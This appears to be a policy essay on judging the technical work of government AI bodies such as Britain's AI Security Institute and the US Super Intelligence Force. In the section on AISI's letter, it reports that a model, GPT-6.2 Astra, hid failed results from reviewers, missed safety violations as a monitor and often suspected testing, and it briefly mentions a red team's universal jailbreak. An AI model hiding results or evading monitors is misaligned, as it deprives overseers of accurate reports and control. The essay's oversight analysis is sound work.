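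Each is one item on AISI's list of publications, so counting the items would be misleading. It is better to pick a piece of work and ask five questions about it:

1. Did the body's own staff do the work?
2. Can outsiders check the method?
3. Did it tell people something they did not already know?
4. Did it arrive in time for a decision?
5. Can anyone name what changed because of it?

Britain's national assessment of university research, the Research Excellence Framework, works in a similar way. Expert panels grade papers on originality, significance and rigour. In the 2021 round, the effects of research outside universities made up a quarter of the overall score. To claim an effect, a department had to show that its own researchers had done the work behind it, and supply evidence the panel could check. AI institutes have to work much faster than universities, so their work also needs to be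 judged on timing.

### Using the tests

A body that uses contractors can still pass the first test, as long as its own staff chose the questions and would recognise a bad answer. But an institute that only manages contracts will struggle when a minister needs to understand a new model by the end of the week.

An institute can pass the second test while keeping its questions secret. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published the number of attempts and the token limits along with the scores, so other specialists could judge how far to trust the results.

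A finding can be new because nobody had measured it before, or because a body that doesn't sell models has confirmed a company's claim. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the science department's announcement of the Frontier AI Trends Report, includes a new measurement. AISI's red team took minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, a roughly 40-fold increase. AISI did not intend the report to make policy recommendations, and the measurement is useful without them.

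The Mythos results were also timely. AISI published them on 13 April, and by 16 April the government had sent business leaders an open letter about AI-enabled hacking, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Ministers therefore had an independent test of the model at about the time they decided to warn companies.

It is much harder to show that the test caused the warning. In the Magenta Book, its guide to evaluating government programmes, the Treasury tells officials to compare what happened with what would have happened anyway. Anthropic's own announcement might have prompted the same letter without the test. Later that month the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the test had made many other countries keen to learn from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*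 (2026). That is evidence of AISI's good reputation, but not that those countries changed anything as a result.

The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, and outsiders have the same difficulty with that claim.

### Counting years of experience

In 2023, Ian Hogarth's Frontier AI Taskforce measured its progress by its researchers' combined years of experience, which rose from three to more than 50 and then to 150. In its first progress report, the taskforce said that if this was the measure of the state's capacity in frontier AI, that capacity had grown by an order of magnitude.

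The figure is a rough measure of an input. Fifty graduates with a year's experience each add as much to the total as five researchers with ten years each, but they could not do the same work. The sum also counts a part-time professor the same as a full-time engineer with equal experience. Someone can also spend years training large models without learning how to test one for dangerous abilities.

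Still, the taskforce had little else to count in September 2023. Hogarth had to hire researchers before they could test anything, and the total showed that he was doing so. The rest of the progress report also covered mostly inputs, such as the advisory board, the new partnerships and the companies' promises of deep access to their models. Some of the planned work would also have relied on outsiders. The taskforce planned to work with the testing group ARC Evals to assess risks just beyond the frontier. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex model, was to lead its cybersecurity work with the firm Trail of Bits.

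The first real test of the taskforce's hiring was the work that followed. The taskforce promised to present its research on the opening day of the Bletchley Park summit, and in May 2024 its successor, the institute, released Inspect, software that anyone could run and criticise. Inspect is much better evidence of ability than 150 years of combined experience, though the institute probably couldn't have built it without hiring good people first.

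Staffing figures would be more useful if they included the number of full-time technical staff and how many had left since the last count. AISI now publishes something close to the first number.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter about the risk that AI will soon improve itself with little human involvement. The next day Burnham quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, and asked AISI to publish it.

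The letter is a statement, so the question is how much of it rests on technical work. The claims below come from Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

| Claim behind Burnham's warning | Basis |
|---|---|
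| The length of hacking tasks that AI can complete was doubling every eight months, and later in under five | AISI's own tests |
| OpenAI's research agents did work in September that it valued at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares | OpenAI's figure |
| AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's figure |
| No known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend | AISI's reading of the research |
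| No reliable evidence shows that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems | AISI's reading of the research |
| AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them | A forecast that the directors called highly uncertain |

Only the first row, on hacking, is AISI's own measurement, and AISI had published both doubling times months earlier. The figures most relevant to self-improvement come from the companies. They are hard to compare because OpenAI's is a price and Anthropic's is a share of the work, and neither shows that AI can build a better model without people.

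The two readings of the research are judgements, but anyone who disagreed could rebut them by producing the missing method or evidence. Making such claims responsibly also takes technical staff who know the field well enough to say that something is missing. The final forecast is much less certain, and the directors were right to say so.

Faisal reports that AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had come out that month, and found it hiding failed results from reviewers. When Astra reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the model's written reasoning. In 85% of runs, Astra suspected that it was being tested. These results would support the directors' worry about oversight, since developers often use one model to monitor another, but it is unclear whether they were in the letter or in a separate document. On 2 December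 AISI published a technical report on the same theme, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which gives specialists more to examine than a letter does.

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four "guardrails" for governments to agree on, according to 10 Downing Street. The guardrails are human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" based on them when Britain hosts the summit in 2027. AISI's promised details of new international standards are due sooner, before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

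The letter may have been only one influence on Burnham. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated, and his office said his view came from several days of conversations with them and with AISI. The previous week, a cyberattack that Burnham said used AI tools had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the commentator Tom Ough, who thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

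Company leaders were also issuing warnings. On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the US government to have the power to halt the development of dangerous models, and said Anthropic would delay training its next one by at least six weeks. Hours later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. They are very unlikely to have been responding to a letter that came out that afternoon.

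The letter probably gave Burnham firmer grounds for a warning he was already inclined to make. This is a fairly rare case in which outsiders can see both an institute's advice and the minister's response. But most of what followed in the first week was more statements. The compact would also need the support of Donald Trump, who said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

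### The Super Intelligence Force

The US Super Intelligence Force is a coordinating body whose leaders all have other demanding jobs. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs OPM, the federal personnel agency. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also a member.

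Since November Clayton has also been the temporary head of the White House cyber office, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026). If the White House has carried out its plan to put senior CAISI officials partly under that office, Clayton now supervises some of the government's main AI testers as well as the group that advises the president on AI.

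None of the four leaders made his career in AI research, but they have powers that researchers lack. Kupor's agency, OPM, decides on direct-hire authority and critical-position pay, two of the rules that make it hard for CAISI to recruit. If the Force persuaded OPM to let CAISI hire 20 specialists at higher salaries, that would help government testing more than most reports could.

Trump told the Force to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and to handle the government's dealings with consumers, religious groups, infrastructure companies and AI developers, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton said it would also look at existing law and at what Congress could do, citing finance, where regulators worked out risk models with the banks. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*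 noted that Trump's announcement did not say what authority the group would have. The Force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. If the 120-day deadline for its report on AI's risks and opportunities runs from Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

Five days before that announcement, Trump and the heads of six companies had signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers:

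- controls to monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- a committee of the company's board to oversee the team and the auditor

Signing the accord was voluntary. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and described the arrangement as self-policing. The auditor reports to the company's board, so the public might never see what it finds. A good auditor could still make a company safer, but to judge that, outsiders would need to know who the auditor was, what access it had and whether it was competent.

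The accord became easier to check on 3 December, when members of the Force met the companies and agreed dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether all six have named an auditor. But the first board reviews may come only a day before the Force's own report is due, too late to inform it much.

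The same meeting produced an example of a technical claim inside a statement. The White House said that recent discoveries about cryptography by AI companies did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The claim could well be right, since the government employs some of the world's best cryptographers. But CNA's summary of the statement doesn't include who made the assessment or what they examined, which a bank would want to know when deciding whether to replace its encryption.

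One other change can be linked to the Force. The Justice Department has set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force, and one of its six duties is to be the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It also takes over the work of an AI task force the department announced in January, so the change is partly a reorganisation. Its value, like the Force's, will depend on what prosecutors do differently.

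### The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce

Britain's newest taskforce works in a different field but has the same measurement problem. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) sets out its mandate to transform public services, spread the use of AI in the public sector and unlock growth across the country. Patrick Vallance chairs the taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister, while the taskforce answers to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The announcement on 24 July gave no budget, staff numbers, targets or deadlines.

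The Cabinet Office said the taskforce would learn from the Vaccine Taskforce. It also said Vallance was best known for leading that body, but Kate Bingham chaired it while Vallance was the government's chief scientific adviser. The comparison is also not very flattering, because Bingham's goals came with measurable targets, whereas the goal to "transform public services" doesn't specify what to measure.

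Judging the new taskforce on its launch alone would be unfair. The appointment of Jade Leung as its security adviser is an input, as years of experience were in 2023. Stronger evidence would be a particular service that now works better, such as a hospital reading scans faster with an AI tool. The taskforce would need figures from before and after the change, and a reason to think the hospital would not have bought the tool anyway.

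Four months is a short time to produce results like that, but it is long enough to choose the services, record how well they work now and publish a date for the first results. It is fair to ask for those at this stage.

### Arrangements that favour technical work

Governments can set up a body in ways that make technical work more likely. The evidence comes from only a few institutes, which differ in size and political support, so some lessons are much better supported than others.

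**Access to models** has the clearest evidence behind it, because nobody can test an unreleased model without it. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have both Mythos and Fable before their release. But AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes how AISI's experts could do little when Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model in September. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. The EU's legal right of access is too new to show whether such powers lead to better tests.

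There is also direct evidence that **computing** affects test results. Mythos Preview got further in AISI's simulated attacks when it could use more tokens, so an institute with less computing would have reported that the model was less capable. The 2023 Frontier AI Taskforce addressed this early. It got its first computing through Downing Street's data science team, and it helped the science department and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a national research supercomputer.

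The evidence on control over hiring is fairly good. AISI, which has a pay allowance and runs its own technical interviews, has grown quickly, while the EU AI Office, which has to follow the Commission's rules, has missed its hiring plans. AISI also had generous funding and was based in an English-speaking city with many AI researchers, so the rules do not explain the whole difference.

Hiring technical leaders first probably helps, because they can judge candidates and attract people who want to work with them. Yarin Gal, for example, joined the British taskforce as research director when the team was still very small. But the EU's safety unit hired several strong specialists during the year and a half it had no permanent head, so hiring leaders first isn't strictly necessary.

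Dated deliverables can ensure that a team produces something, but they don't ensure that the work is good. The Bletchley Park summit gave Hogarth's team a fixed deadline, and the team grew quickly. NIST's target of eight reports on frontier models in 2027 gives Congress something definite to check.

There is less evidence about **outside review**, mainly because AI institutes are so new. The best examples come from other public bodies.

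### Audits and reviews

The National Audit Office, which checks British government spending, divides value for money into economy, efficiency and effectiveness. For AISI, that would mean asking whether it pays more than it needs to for staff and computing, how much good testing it gets for the money, and whether the tests make anyone safer. An auditor could answer the first question from accounts, but answering the last requires people who understand AI. The audit office published its investigation of the Vaccine Taskforce in December 2020, while the taskforce was still buying vaccines, so a review can take place while the work is still going on.

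Funders also look at whether research suits their purpose, as the 2026 review of the Alan Turing Institute shows. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the institute to concentrate on defence and national security, and warned that ministers could review its long-term funding the following year. An institute can publish excellent papers and still be poor value to a funder who wanted something else. Judging research this way is reasonable as long as the funder says what it wants in advance. If ministers change the purpose and then mark the institute down for its earlier work, the review measures obedience more than quality.

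In 2025, Kyle promised in *Letter AI Security Institute* to keep both Houses of Parliament informed about AISI's work. Updates from a minister are useful, but the minister chooses what goes into them, so MPs also need to question the institute's staff.

In September, the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that AISI had been slow to reply to its request for a meeting. Its chair, Liam Byrne, called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". But the committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce, so the meeting would not have been a review of AISI.

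MPs have had more success with the prime minister. Burnham discussed AISI's advice with the Liaison Committee on 30 November and followed up the same day with a two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). In the United States, Budd, Khanna and five Democratic senators have pressed the White House about its control of CAISI and its testing. The House science committee has considered the center's budget and legal status.

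These exchanges about access, powers, money and secrecy don't settle whether the institutes' tests are any good. To find out, a committee could ask a few independent specialists to choose three or four evaluations, read the transcripts and try to repeat the results. Reviewers can get security clearance, so AISI could not object that its tests are too sensitive for anyone to see. It would be harder to find specialists who do not work for AISI, the developers or an organisation that hopes to get money from either.

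### What the tests can miss

One objection is that any test of outputs will reward whatever is easiest to count. This is a serious problem for targets such as eight reports a year, because an institute could split one good study into three reports. Asking five questions about a single piece of work reduces the problem, especially if a reviewer picks the work. But it may still favour tests of hacking ability, which produce a clear score, over research on whether chatbots slowly change people's political opinions. A funder can allow for this by choosing examples from each of an institute's main subjects and accepting that some good research will find nothing.

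The most important advice may be confidential, so outsiders can't count it. The November letter was public only because Burnham asked for it to be. Otherwise, people would have seen a new Cabinet committee without knowing what AISI had told him.

A reviewer with clearance can apply the same tests to secret work, asking whether AISI's staff did it, whether a warning came in time and what changed as a result. The institute could help by keeping a dated record of each warning and what happened next. It could later publish the number of warnings and describe those that are no longer sensitive. The record would have to include false alarms, because leaving them out would make any institute look good.

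The objection about coordinating bodies is the easiest to accept. The Super Intelligence Force and the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce can do their jobs without running experiments, so the lack of a benchmark should not count against them. For them, the last two tests matter most. If the Force gets two agencies to share test results they previously withheld, or gets CAISI permission to pay a biologist properly, it has done something useful. Either change could be checked, because it would have a date, a document and someone who could confirm it.
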